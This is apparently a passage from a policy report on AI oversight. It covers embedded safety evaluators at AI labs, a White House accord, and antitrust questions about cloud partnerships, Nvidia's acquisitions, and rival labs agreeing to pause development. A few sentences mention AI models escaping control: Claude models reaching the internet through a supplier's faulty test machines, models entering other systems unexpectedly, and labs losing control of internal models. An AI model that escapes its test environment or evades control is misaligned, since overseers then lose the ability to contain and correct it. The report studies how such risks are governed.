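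Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way (terms quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because a finding looks bad (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

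In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce is unusually frank about the pilot's limits. The pilot will last six weeks from early December, and Transluce is taking no payment. Embedded evaluators were meant to reach the models that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce can't publish results about those models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report.

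| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Resident bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses them** | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Government |
| **Access** | Close to that of the company's own risk staff | Agreed models, data and employees | A handful of models, selected tests and past records | Nearly everything, by law |
| **Publication** | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Findings are mostly secret |
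| **Power to order a change** | None | None | None | Yes |
| **Progress by early December** | One assessment out in November | Agreement signed | Due to begin | Routine for decades |

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with resident bank examiners, but the last column shows where the comparison fails. Unlike an embedded evaluator, a bank examiner can stay even when the firm objects. An embedded evaluator can publish, which bank examiners mostly can't, but has no other way to make a developer act. Publicity may be a strong sanction for a company that is about to sell shares, but it is weak if the report leaves out important evidence.

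Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. JPMorgan's 110 examiners missed the trades that mattered, which supports his point. But the evaluators have narrower subjects, and a team studying one training run needs to read much less than one responsible for the whole company.

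An embedded team can also inspect only the company's own systems. The test machines that let Claude models reach the internet belonged to a supplier, Irregular, so evaluators at Anthropic would have had to inspect Irregular's equipment as well to find the fault. Evaluators at a company that built all its own tests could have found it without leaving the company. EU financial regulators already inspect suppliers directly, and AI evaluators could ask for a similar right in developers' contracts.

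### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results.

The accord is voluntary. It carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge, and doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. A company could keep its promise by hiring a friendly auditor to run only a few tests.

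The administration has since given it a timetable. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed that by December 31 they would have the internal team and outside auditor in place and announce how they will stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly (The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a first board committee meeting.

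On October 4, Trump announced a separate body that is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is due by the start of February, just after the companies' last deadline.

OpenAI presents its four assessments as part of its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge of September 12, and takes the omission as a sign of retreat. Although a vague agreement can give companies that had promised nothing a reason to do something, it can also give companies that had promised a lot a lower standard to meet.

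The signatories are nearly all large and American. Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest clouds, didn't sign, and neither did Mistral, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

### Deep supervision of a few, or lighter rules for many

Supervisors can become too close to the companies they watch. AI developers choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that embarrasses one developer may lose access to the others. Mowshowitz also questions Goodfire's independence. He thinks its assessment looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly refused the offer.

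Government supervisors face such pressure too. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. The researchers traced much of the state examiners' leniency to concern for the local economy, and found no support for the popular explanation that they hoped for jobs at the banks.

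California has not been lenient so far, though it has a reason to be, since most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there. In November it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and about 80 other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Three OpenAI employees who worked on safety lost their jobs that autumn and said they feared the company was abandoning its promise on evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the break-in. Evaluators who depend on such contacts would lose sources if employees became afraid to help, so whistleblower protections, which California's law includes, may matter as much as the evaluators' own contracts.

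Supervision can also protect the supervised companies from competition. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million but 0.01 percent for one that earns $50 billion. Exempting small developers spares them this cost, but a bank or hospital may still prefer a supplier that outsiders have inspected, even if an exempt developer is just as careful.

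The exemption also weakens safety. Deep supervision of a few companies seems right for dangers that appear first at the frontier, such as a developer losing control of a very capable internal model, because there are few places to look and the evidence from banks suggests that close attention works. But some dangers spread when someone publishes a model's weights, and a regime that covers only the leaders will miss the release that matters most to criminals. Open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months in AISI's July comparison, so supervisors at the leading companies could at least warn defenders what to expect.

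A second trigger, based on capability, would cover more of the gap. A developer of any size would have to pass a government test before releasing the weights of a model that could build working exploits on its own. The test would have to be quick and cheap enough for a small company, and the requirement would have to reach companies abroad. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to work on its safeguards, and a European or American agency with a copy could have run many tests in that time. The agency couldn't have stopped Z.ai, a Chinese company, from publishing the weights, but it could have told hosting companies on its own territory not to serve the model. That order wouldn't have affected people who run the model at home.

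## Safety in the antitrust review of AI partnerships and acquisitions

Merger review lets an authority act when one company buys another or ties itself closely to it, rather than waiting until a company is powerful enough for special supervision. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share this work in the United States, the European Commission does it in the EU, and the CMA does it in the UK.

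A company that buys a rival is making a *horizontal* deal. A *vertical* deal joins companies in different layers, such as a cloud company and a developer. A vertical deal doesn't change the HHI of either market, so the authority can't presume harm from market shares. Once it has established jurisdiction, the authority asks whether the merged company could shut out rivals, whether doing so would be profitable, and whether the deal's benefits outweigh the harm.

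American judges want detailed evidence on these points. Mondaq lists five vertical merger cases since 2018 in which courts ruled on the merits, and the government lost most of them. Judges looked at what had happened after similar deals and gave weight to binding promises to keep supplying rivals.

### When shutting out a rival pays

Suppose a cloud company buys an AI developer. A rival developer with 10 million subscribers rents $1 billion of computing capacity a year from the cloud company, which makes $300 million in profit on the rental. If the rival could get the same capacity elsewhere at the same price, the cloud company's refusal to supply it would hardly hurt it. But suppose the rival would have to pay more elsewhere, raise its own price and lose 3 million subscribers. Half of them would move to the cloud company's own developer, and each would bring in $120 of profit a year.

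1.5 million × $120 = $180 million gained, against $300 million lost

The refusal is unprofitable if the cloud company can't sell the freed capacity to anyone else, as the calculation assumes, but during a shortage it probably can.

| Cloud company's position | Profit lost on capacity | Profit gained from subscribers | Net effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns no developer, can't resell the capacity | $300 million | $0 | −$300 million |
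| Owns the developer, can't resell the capacity | $300 million | $180 million | −$120 million |
| Owns the developer, resells half | $150 million | $180 million | +$30 million |
| Owns the developer, resells all of it | $0 | $180 million | +$180 million |
| Owns 30 percent of the developer, resells half | $150 million | $54 million | −$96 million |

A minority stake weakens the incentive to refuse service but doesn't remove it, since a 30 percent owner would still gain $54 million by refusing if it could resell all the capacity. The cloud company could also keep the rival as a customer but serve it late or charge it more, which costs less than refusing.

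The authority then weighs the benefits. Suppose the purchase removes a double margin and lets the developer charge its own 5 million subscribers $1 a month less, saving them $60 million a year. If the rival charges its remaining 7 million subscribers $2 a month more, they pay an extra $168 million a year. Customers as a group are $108 million a year worse off, so the authority would have grounds to object.

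### What the FTC found inside three partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. The FTC's staff study, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on those documents and public reports.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
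| **Reported investment** | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| **Developer's reported promise to buy cloud services** | "Billions" | At least $4 billion, not counting anything promised with the latest $4 billion investment | At least $3 billion |

By these figures, Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it.

The partnerships restricted the developers in different ways. OpenAI had publicly named Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. At least one agreement prevented a developer from releasing a model through its own API before the model was available on its partner's cloud. The agreement also prevented the developer from attracting customers to its API by offering substantially better models there.

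Leaving a cloud provider takes time even when a contract allows it. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that the company was still moving its work to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began.

The cloud companies had limited formal control over the AI developers. Amazon and Google, for example, held non-voting shares in Anthropic, according to public reports. But at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, but OpenAI said it would still host regular meetings for stakeholders, partly to collaborate more closely on "safety and security". Such meetings can improve safety, but they can also give an investor more influence than its shares provide.

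The cloud companies learned a lot about developers that were both their partners and their competitors. At least one saw weekly revenue trends and customer numbers for its partner's API, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. In one document, a company described employees who worked inside its partner as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

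The study also contains evidence on how much a refusal might cost a cloud company. One of the companies wrote that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity it had built or use it internally. Microsoft said in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity". Such a shortage makes the rows of the table where refusal is profitable more realistic. The FTC's staff found no proof that any of the three companies had refused a developer for this reason, and they weren't assessing whether anyone had broken the law.

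The study withholds many names and figures to protect confidential information, so readers often can't tell which partnership contained a given term. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, voted to publish the study but objected to the part about possible effects on competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he calls that part speculation because the staff had studied only three partnerships between five companies. His objection doesn't affect the description of the contracts, which is the more useful part of the study.

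### Why the UK let five AI deals through

The CMA can review a deal that gives one company *material influence* over another's policy, which requires much less than a majority of the shares. It can also review a move from material influence to actual control. In either case, the deal must have a sufficient connection with the UK. When the CMA examined Anthropic's partnerships, that meant UK turnover above £70 million or a combined 25 percent share of supply.

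| Deal | Did the CMA have jurisdiction? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft and Mistral** | No | The agreements didn't make Mistral dependent on Microsoft |
| **Microsoft and Inflection** | Yes, but it cleared the deal in September 2024 | Inflection's core team and technology moved to Microsoft, but it had little business in the UK |
| **Amazon and Anthropic** | No | Anthropic's UK turnover was too low, and the companies fell short of the 25 percent share |
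| **Google and Anthropic** | No | Google lacked material influence, and Anthropic's UK turnover was too low |
| **Microsoft and OpenAI** | No | Microsoft had influence from 2019 but hadn't gained control |

Contracts alone can create material influence if they make a developer dependent enough. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had mostly applied this concept to minority shareholdings and was able to develop it in the AI cases. In Inflection's case, the CMA gave considerable weight to the transfer of the team and its know-how, according to Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships*. A company therefore can't escape British review simply by hiring a start-up's people instead of buying its shares.

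Google had invested in Anthropic, supplied it with computing capacity, sold Anthropic's models and advised it on key decisions, according to TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that this wasn't a merger it could review (*Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024). The East Anglian Daily Times reported that Anthropic's turnover was also too low to meet the turnover test.

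The decision on OpenAI was harder. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman without warning Microsoft, and he returned as chief executive four days later. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had helped to bring him back and might now control the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concludes that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had just gained more freedom to get computing capacity from other companies.

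The CMA didn't investigate in 2019, when Microsoft gained its influence over OpenAI, because OpenAI wasn't selling anything in the UK. By the time OpenAI was important, the legal deadline for reviewing that change had passed. The decision therefore doesn't clear the partnership of competition concerns. The CMA had worried that Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models from rivals in cloud computing and office software, but never had to decide whether that was likely.

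It also didn't examine what Microsoft's influence meant for safety. OpenAI's non-profit board existed to keep the company to its mission of benefiting humanity. If an investor could in practice reverse the board's decisions, that would weaken a safety mechanism even if it didn't affect customers.

Since January 2025, a newer test has let the CMA review some deals in which one company has at least 33 percent of a UK market and more than £350 million of UK turnover, even if the other sells very little. This removes much of the obstacle in Anthropic's case, but the CMA can still review a deal only if the buyer gains material influence.

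### Nvidia and Meta in late 2026

In 2025, Nvidia announced a deal with Groq, a start-up whose chips run trained models quickly. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder and other staff, but didn't buy the company. The deal was reportedly worth between $17 billion and $20 billion.

American companies must notify the authorities before large purchases of shares or assets. Mondaq explains that a non-exclusive licence combined with job offers often falls outside this rule. But an authority can still challenge an anticompetitive acquisition that the companies did not have to report. Lawyers disagree about whether the transfer of a team counts as an acquisition. National Law Review cites a legal scholar, David Wong, who argues that it should if the start-up's value lies in its staff and their know-how. It also describes press reports that the Justice Department is investigating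 whether Nvidia structured a deal of this kind to avoid review and has formally asked for information. Nvidia defends the deal as an example of how the American system promotes innovation.

The department is also asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report that cites two unnamed people. Officials reportedly asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". The department declined to comment. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not what officials had asked, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

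Nvidia could shut out rivals without removing any models from the library. If Hugging Face's software supported new AMD or Google chips six months late, developers would have a reason to stay with Nvidia. Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep working with other chip and cloud companies.

Investigators have also explored whether Nvidia offered scarce AI chips more generously to customers that bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* If so, Nvidia would be using its strong position in one layer to win sales in another.

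European authorities may not be able to review the Hugging Face purchase in the usual way. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that Hugging Face has annual revenue of only $150 million, while EU review normally requires at least two of the companies to have EU turnover above €250 million each. Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, so turnover is a poor measure of what Nvidia expects to gain. Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate. They fear that Europe would become less dependent on a few models but more dependent on Nvidia's chips.

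Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out work among AI chips, was also below the EU threshold when Nvidia bought it. Italy referred the purchase to the Commission, which cleared it in December 2024. Nvidia challenged the Commission's power to review the purchase, and an EU court is due to rule on 16 December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review an acquisition of Hugging Face through a similar referral. Otherwise, the Commission could still use this process, but a member state would have to refer the deal first.

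The Commission's case against Meta concerns chatbots' access to WhatsApp rather than a merger. The Commission can impose interim measures before it finishes its investigation, but only if there is an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Meta had argued that outside chatbots strain WhatsApp's systems, a reliability claim that a final decision would have to test.

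| Matter | Officially confirmed | Known only from press reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia and Groq** | The licence and the hiring | The Justice Department's request for information |
| **Nvidia and Hugging Face** | The planned purchase | The Justice Department's inquiry and its questions |
| **Nvidia and Run:ai** | The Commission's review and Nvidia's court challenge | None of the main facts |
| **Meta and WhatsApp** | The Commission's interim measures | None of the main facts |

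### Where a safety argument fits in the law

Safety fits most easily into merger law as a form of product quality. Authorities already count a loss of quality as harm, so they could object if a merged company gave rivals' customers slower security fixes. But this approach works badly for misuse, because the victims usually aren't customers in the market under review.

The merging companies can also present better safety as an *efficiency*, a benefit that may outweigh a loss of competition. They have to prove that the benefit is real, depends on the merger, and reaches the customers who would otherwise suffer. American courts are rarely persuaded. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring St. Luke's, an Idaho hospital system, to sell a medical practice it had bought. The judges accepted that the purchase might improve care, but held that this didn't excuse the loss of competition.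 The doctors could also have shared electronic records without merging.

When Illumina bought Grail, which sells a blood test for many kinds of cancer, it argued that the purchase would get the test to patients sooner and save lives. The FTC rejected this argument for lack of proof, and in 2023 an appeals court upheld that part of its decision. An AI developer will find it even harder to prove that a purchase would prevent a catastrophe, since Illumina at least had a test and clinical data.

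Nvidia might argue that it could better protect Hugging Face from attacks like the one in July. The FTC or a court would then ask why Hugging Face couldn't simply buy the same protection.

Companies also use safety to justify refusing to supply a rival. They often don't need a justification in the United States, where even a monopolist generally has no duty to deal with its competitors. When they do need one, judges sometimes accept safety. In *Epic v. Apple* (2023), a federal appeals court agreed that security and privacy were legitimate reasons for Apple to control which apps run on iPhones.

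EU courts have been more demanding of companies that cite safety. Hilti, a dominant maker of nail guns, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails in them, arguing that those nails were dangerous. In 1991 an EU court ruled that Hilti should have complained to the British safety authorities instead of driving the nails off the market itself. That reasoning is less convincing for AI, because often no authority has the power or expertise to act on such a complaint. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the EU's highest court allowed a narrower defence, under which a dominant platform can refuse to connect an outside app if doing so would endanger the platform's security.

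An authority can also approve a deal with conditions, but the conditions have to address harm to competition. The FTC couldn't require Hugging Face to test every model for dangerous biological capabilities as a condition of approving its purchase by Nvidia, unless it could link the tests to a competition problem. Companies can offer more than the law requires. Google promised to keep the products of Wiz, a cloud-security company, available on rival clouds, though the Justice Department cleared the $32 billion purchase without conditions.

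Sometimes another part of government judges safety. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin wanted to combine their rocket-launch businesses. The Defense Department supported the plan because it would make access to space more reliable. The FTC approved it despite the harm to competition, but required equal treatment of other companies, limits on access to their information, and a compliance officer appointed by the Defense Department.

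This arrangement suits AI better than asking competition lawyers to judge a model's dangers. A body such as AISI could assess the safety claim, and the competition authority could then decide how much competition to give up for it. Existing security reviews cover only some deals. The main American review examines foreign investors, so it wouldn't normally cover Nvidia's purchase of New York-based Hugging Face. The UK government can review purchases in sensitive fields, including AI, even when the buyer is British.

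### Blocking a safer deal or believing a bad excuse

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has weak security, with a 4 percent chance each year that thieves steal its model's weights and cause $5 billion of harm to the public. If the cloud company bought the developer, it could cut that chance to 1 percent, reducing the expected harm by $150 million a year. This is more than the $108 million customers would lose from higher prices, so blocking the purchase would be a mistake. Under the usual rules, an authority might still block it because most of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers.

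If the developer could instead cut the chance to 2 percent by renting secure facilities from the cloud company, the purchase itself would add only one percentage point of protection, worth $50 million, which is less than the customers' loss. The requirement to count only benefits that depend on the merger therefore changes the right answer in this case.

A buyer may also fail to deliver the security it promises. UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, bought the payments company Change Healthcare in 2022 after the Justice Department failed to stop the deal in court. The government had argued that UnitedHealth would misuse rival insurers' data, but the judge trusted the company's internal barriers to prevent this. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change through a system that lacked a basic login check. They stole data on about 190 million people and disrupted payments to hospitals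 and pharmacies. UnitedHealth blamed old technology that it was still upgrading 16 months after the purchase. Having a rich owner evidently hadn't made Change secure, though the attack doesn't show that it would have been safer alone.

Both errors are hard to reverse. An authority struggles to separate two companies once they have merged their staff and systems, and nobody can recover stolen weights. If the evidence doesn't clearly favor either decision, the authority could let the companies share security services under a contract and see whether protection improves before it rules on the merger. The companies would object to the delay, and they would have good reason to if thieves were already trying to steal the weights.

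### Access promises, information barriers and safety teams

Authorities often approve vertical deals if the merged company promises to supply rivals. Illumina made this kind of promise when it offered its customers 12-year contracts. A similar promise about AI models could commit a developer to selling a capability that it later finds is dangerous. The promise therefore needs an exception that lets the developer restrict releases, as long as it applies the same criteria to its own products as to rivals'.

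Equal-timing clauses, which bar a developer from offering a model through its own API before the model is available on its partner's cloud, also need a safety exception. Without one, the developer can't start with a few vetted users whom it monitors itself. It has to wait until the partner can run the same checks, or release the model more widely than it would like.

Access promises can also help safety researchers. Many of them download models from Hugging Face, so they would benefit if Nvidia made a binding promise to keep the library open. When Nvidia bought SchedMD in December 2025, specialists worried about access to the company's open-source software, because supercomputers that matter to national security rely on it.

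An *information barrier* stops employees who handle a rival's secrets from sharing them with colleagues who could exploit them. The FTC's findings show why an authority might want one between a cloud company and its AI partner. But engineers who work inside a partner company know how the two companies' systems fit together, and they may be the first to notice a dangerous mismatch. Anthropic and Irregular had no such barrier between them and still misunderstood each other about an internet connection. A badly designed barrier could make such misunderstandings more common.

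Suppose an engineer at Hugging Face discovers that a malicious model can take over any computer that uses unreleased software from a chipmaker that competes with Nvidia. She suspects that Nvidia's software has the same flaw. A strict barrier would forbid her to tell Nvidia anything about the competitor's product. A better barrier would let her report the flaw to a small security team at Nvidia without revealing the product's features or release date. The team would log each message for an outside monitor, and its members would stay out of product and pricing work for, say, a year afterwards.

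Such a team costs money, and the year away from product work may make it hard to recruit good engineers. The monitor would also need enough technical knowledge to recognise when a supposed security warning was really a summary of a rival's plans.

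## When rivals may agree to slow down or share safety work

After a merger, managers can delay a product or share test results without asking anyone outside the company. Rival companies need an agreement to do these things together, and courts are suspicious of such agreements.

Anthropic decided on its own to limit Mythos Preview to vetted users. If it had agreed with OpenAI that neither company would release a model with similar hacking ability for six months, customers could have accused them of restricting output.

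Whether a company needs its rivals' agreement to slow down depends on how many rivals it has, and has little to do with integration. A monopolist can pause alone, while competitors may each be reluctant to pause unless the others do too. Google could delay a Gemini model by itself whether it owned one layer of the AI industry or five.

Courts have good reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to slow down. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $3 billion over six months on a better model, but expect neither to win customers because both models will improve. If they agree to wait six months, each can put off the spending without losing business. The agreement would benefit both developers even if the new models were perfectly safe, and customers would have to wait longer for better models.

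### Two legal tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the *per se rule*, some agreements, including plain agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, are illegal whatever the companies' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also has competitive benefits, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

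Safety may not count as a benefit even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who weren't customers. But he doubts a developer's lawyers would want to spend years testing that in court.

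| Cooperation | Likely test | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharing threat information** | Rule of reason, with extra protection for cyber threats | Exchanging prices, customer lists or product plans |
| **Joint testing** | Rule of reason | Revealing unreleased models and launch dates |
| **Common release standards** | Rule of reason, if each company decides for itself whether to follow them | Binding promises, or standards designed to keep rivals out |
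| **Agreed limits on pace** | Possibly the per se rule | A duty to stop work, with penalties for continuing |

### From threat reports to a joint pause

Suppose OpenAI notices that 4,000 accounts are sending questions designed to copy its model. It could give Anthropic and Google the accounts' network addresses and scrambled versions of the questions, which would let the companies check for matches without revealing the text. OpenAI could do this without disclosing its prices or release plans.

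In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, the statement covered technical information such as the signatures of attacks and ways to block them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted such sharing from the antitrust laws. But according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the act doesn't cover newer risks such as distillation. If rival AI companies also agreed to ban the same customers, those customers could sue them for organising a boycott.

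Joint testing is a little riskier, because testers may learn what a rival is about to release. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason. If the companies also notify the authorities, plaintiffs can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages.

Suppose a joint test would save a developer $10 million, but its lawyers estimate a 5 percent chance of losing a lawsuit over $100 million of harm. The developer would decline if it faced triple damages, with an expected cost of $15 million, but go ahead if it faced only actual damages, with an expected cost of $5 million. Just Security points out that researchers with an urgent finding often have no formal contract to register. The act also excludes agreements that restrict output.

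Amodei has proposed a common release standard with capability checkpoints, according to Holland & Knight. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, its developer would have to complete specified safety checks before developing or releasing it further. Companies often write standards together lawfully, but they can also use standards against competitors. In 1980, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared that a fire-safety association would approve plastic pipes, so they and their allies recruited about 230 people to join and vote against plastic. In 1988, the Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying.

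An agreement to slow development carries the most antitrust risk. Felstead analyses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities and pauses if the model fails. The developer then notifies others, who pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. A court could apply the per se rule if the developers sign a contract to pause, but there is no agreement to challenge if each decides for itself. Verification and penalties would make a pause credible, but they would also help prove that an agreement exists.

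In a middle version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when to pause. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still stop another's work. Recent cases about pricing software suggest that using a middleman doesn't reliably protect companies from antitrust claims. In July 2026 an appeals court revived a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing prices by giving private data to the same software supplier and following its recommendations. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

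Rivals have also cooperated in ways that hold safety back. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The Commission accepted other parts of the carmakers' technical cooperation, so regulators can sometimes distinguish useful standards from restrictions on competition.

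### The guidelines that disappeared

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Companies lost an official explanation of how the agencies would judge a joint project, although the withdrawal made no new conduct illegal.

The guidelines also described *safety zones*, in which the authorities would normally not challenge a project. One covered companies with a combined market share of up to 20 percent. The other covered research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. Under the second, OpenAI and Anthropic might have qualified for a joint research project if Google, Meta and xAI counted as the three other groups. A project including all five companies probably wouldn't have qualified. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se, so the guidelines had never protected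 a joint pause.

The authorities were preparing replacements by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Several groups, including the research organisation RAND, asked them to address AI safety.

### From a staff letter to a lawsuit

In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so and everyone could verify it. In July, employees of AI companies called for an international slowdown and asked for the government's support in a petition known as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. American law generally lets competitors jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would restrict all of them.

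In an essay on September 12, Amodei went further and called for coordination between companies. He wanted the government to mediate their talks, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Both could be right about different steps, since a company can invite embedded evaluators on its own, but a shared limit on training compute requires an agreement with its rivals.

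Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He feared that leading companies would use safety rules to keep out newcomers. He may have been suspicious partly because the companies asked for so much. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes them asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes much further than Amodei's waiver for conversations.

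Stanley Woodward, who was leading the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could allow safety cooperation and offered a meeting to any developer with a specific concern.

On September 18 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in a proposed class action. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The complaint relies heavily on executives' public support for Amodei's proposal.

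The subscribers would have to prove that these statements amounted to an agreement. They may also have trouble showing that the agreement harmed them. Another judge recently dismissed claims that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because the consumers who sued had no evidence that better search options would have existed without the deals.

### What followed from October to December

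On October 7, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed another structure for safety talks. By early December, neither the FTC nor the Justice Department appears to have issued guidance on AI safety cooperation.

The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The president's support doesn't exempt those meetings from antitrust law. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved their scheme to raise petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The accord mostly concerns controls inside each company, so the meetings should be fairly safe from antitrust challenge unless the companies use them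 to agree on release dates or prices.

In November the Justice Department set up an AI task force led by Woodward and another official. On December 3 it announced guidance, but the guidance covers how prosecutors should judge a company's internal compliance programme, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). A developer still has to ask to find out whether it can share test results with a rival.

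On July 23 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced a more direct proposal, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would protect some safety cooperation, including joint delays. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The Senate failed to open debate on that bill in July, and no exemption appears to have become law by early December.

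Even the existing protection for sharing cyber threats was due to expire on December 11. The House had voted to extend it to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Schiff–Banks bill will lapse in early January if Congress doesn't pass it. One of its sponsors, George Whitesides, also co-chairs a new group of House members working on AI safety, so somebody may well reintroduce it.

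### Has legal uncertainty stopped useful cooperation?

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that fear of a lawsuit can deter cooperation that a court would allow. Jonathan Kanter, who used to lead the antitrust division, replies that companies need no exemption for legitimate safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, says existing laws can deal with dangerous or defective products.

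These views conflict less than they seem to. Kanter is probably right about most threat reports, and Felstead about the legal danger of a binding pause. They disagree more about whether a cautious company lawyer will approve the cases in between. The September lawsuit supports Felstead on this point, because it came six days after Amodei's essay and no promise from Woodward could have prevented it. But it is limited evidence, since even weak lawsuits can be filed and this one may fail.

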